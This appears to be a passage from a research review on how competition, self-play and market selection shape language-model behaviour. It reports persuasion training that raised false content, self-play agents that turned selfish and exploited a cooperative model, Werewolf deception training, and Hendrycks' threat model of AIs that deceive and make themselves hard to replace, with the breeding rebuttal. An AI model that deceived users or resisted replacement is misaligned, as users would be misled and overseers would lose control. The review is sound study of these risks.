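False content increased in five of the six cases. The 14% increase for Llama's sales pitches was from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more misleading pitches among 1,024 products. The increase for Qwen on social media was much larger, at about 32 more posts in 1,024. In one example, a post gave the number of deaths in a bombing as 80 instead of 78.

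More deception didn't always go with more success. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading with almost no gain in sales, while Llama's social media posts won more often and contained less false information. The increase in persuasiveness seems real, at least in sales. In a test with human readers, the pitches Llama wrote after training won 56% of comparisons with those it wrote before.

El and Zou compared the trained models only with the untrained ones. Further training on a model's own output might itself change how often it makes things up, so another control could train on messages chosen at random. The experiment also cannot show that competition between agents caused the change, because both messages came from the same model, and training on the one people prefer is much like ordinary training on human approval.

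### Self-play with language models

Training by self-play can make language models more selfish, even if they start out cooperative. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues trained several open models on a disguised prisoner's dilemma and two games about dividing items, one of which let players exchange messages before making proposals. When each agent learned only from its own points, scores in all three games fell to the level of greedy play. The trained agents could also exploit a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, which was too ready to cooperate.

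The researchers then used a learning rule that takes account of the opponent's interests. An action's advantage is how much better it turned out than expected. If A₁ and A₂ are the advantages for the agent and its opponent, the rule replaces the agent's usual learning signal in round t with

A₁(t) + βγ A₂(t) Σ_{k<t} γ^(t−k) A₁(k).

The sum measures how well the game has gone for the agent so far, with γ giving recent rounds more weight. The second term strengthens actions that also benefit the opponent if the game has gone well, and discourages them if it has gone badly. β sets the strength of this effect.

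Agents trained this way cooperated with each other but punished greedy players. A new agent that trained selfishly against a frozen copy of one of these agents learned to cooperate with it instead of exploiting it. Weis and colleagues got small sequence models to cooperate without such a rule by training them against a mixed pool of opponents. Piche and colleagues also drew some opponents from saved earlier versions of the agent, but did not replace weak agents with copies of strong ones.

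*Elo-Evolve* (2026) trains a small language model to give better responses by matching it against three others according to their Elo ratings. The opponents' answers come from a collection prepared beforehand, so the opponents cannot adapt to the model being trained.

No published study seems to have trained a language model by self-play or in a league and then measured its honesty outside the game. *Multi-agent KTO* (2025) trained a model to play Werewolf, in which some players must hide who they are. The paper compares the resulting deception to bluffing in poker and says such abilities should stay confined to games. That aim is sensible, but whether training achieves it needs to be tested.

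In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026), models showed more antisocial traits after playing competitive games, especially against malicious opponents. Repeating the models' original instructions often made this worse. These results give some reason to check whether copying the winners selects for exploitative strategies, but the study examined the effects of interacting with other models, not selection over many rounds of training.

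A direct test could train copies of one model on Werewolf by self-play, in a league, and in a league that also copies winners. Another group could train for equally long on a game with no hidden information. All the models would then answer the same questions outside the game, including some that give them a reason to mislead the user. Comparing the Werewolf groups would show whether the league or the copying added to the effect of learning to bluff.

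### Natural selection or breeding?

These experiments bear on a wider argument that competition will make AI systems selfish. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made it in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection requires variation, inheritance and differences in success. Hendrycks expects AI systems to meet all three conditions, because there will be many versions, developers will build new ones from old ones, and people will use some more than others. He also expects competition to push companies and countries to adopt whatever works and to relax safeguards.

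Hendrycks argues that this kind of selection tends to favour selfish traits. A system is selfish in this sense if it spreads at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. Systems that deceived people or made themselves hard to replace could therefore become more common, and humans would gradually lose control.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) that AI development is more like breeding than natural selection. Unlike wild animals, which had to survive without help, dogs were bred by people who often favoured the docile ones. Developers can likewise keep obedient systems and discard the rest. Even a fiercely competitive market need not produce selfish AI if customers want obedient systems. Boudry and Friederich accept that the danger would be greater if people lost control over which systems got copied.

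The arithmetic market supports part of each argument. The designers chose the payment rule, as breeders choose which traits to select for, and got the short answers it rewarded. They also got wrong answers, which it did not reward. Similarly, people who bred bulldogs for flat faces also produced dogs that have trouble breathing. Deliberate selection avoids a harmful trait only if the person choosing can detect it and is willing to reject an otherwise successful candidate that has it.

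If a market charged one unit per token and fined wrong answers that the buyer checked, the amount of checking needed to favor accurate agents would depend on the size of the fine. The average agent at the end of the accuracy market used 443 tokens and was right 94% of the time. The average agent at the end of the token market used 160 tokens and was right 10% of the time. The accurate agent would pay 283 units more for tokens but make 0.84 fewer errors per question, so it would do better only if the expected fine for an error exceeded 283/0.84, or about 337 units. With a fine of 500, the buyer would have to check just over two-thirds of answers. A buyer who checked one in ten would need a fine of nearly 3,400.

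The comparison with breeding is weaker when nobody chooses for the population as a whole. In the simulation by Willis and colleagues, each user picked the agent that seemed to bring the highest payoff, much as a farmer might choose an animal. But much of the harm from a selfish agent fell on other users, so even a user who checked the agents carefully would have had a reason to choose one.
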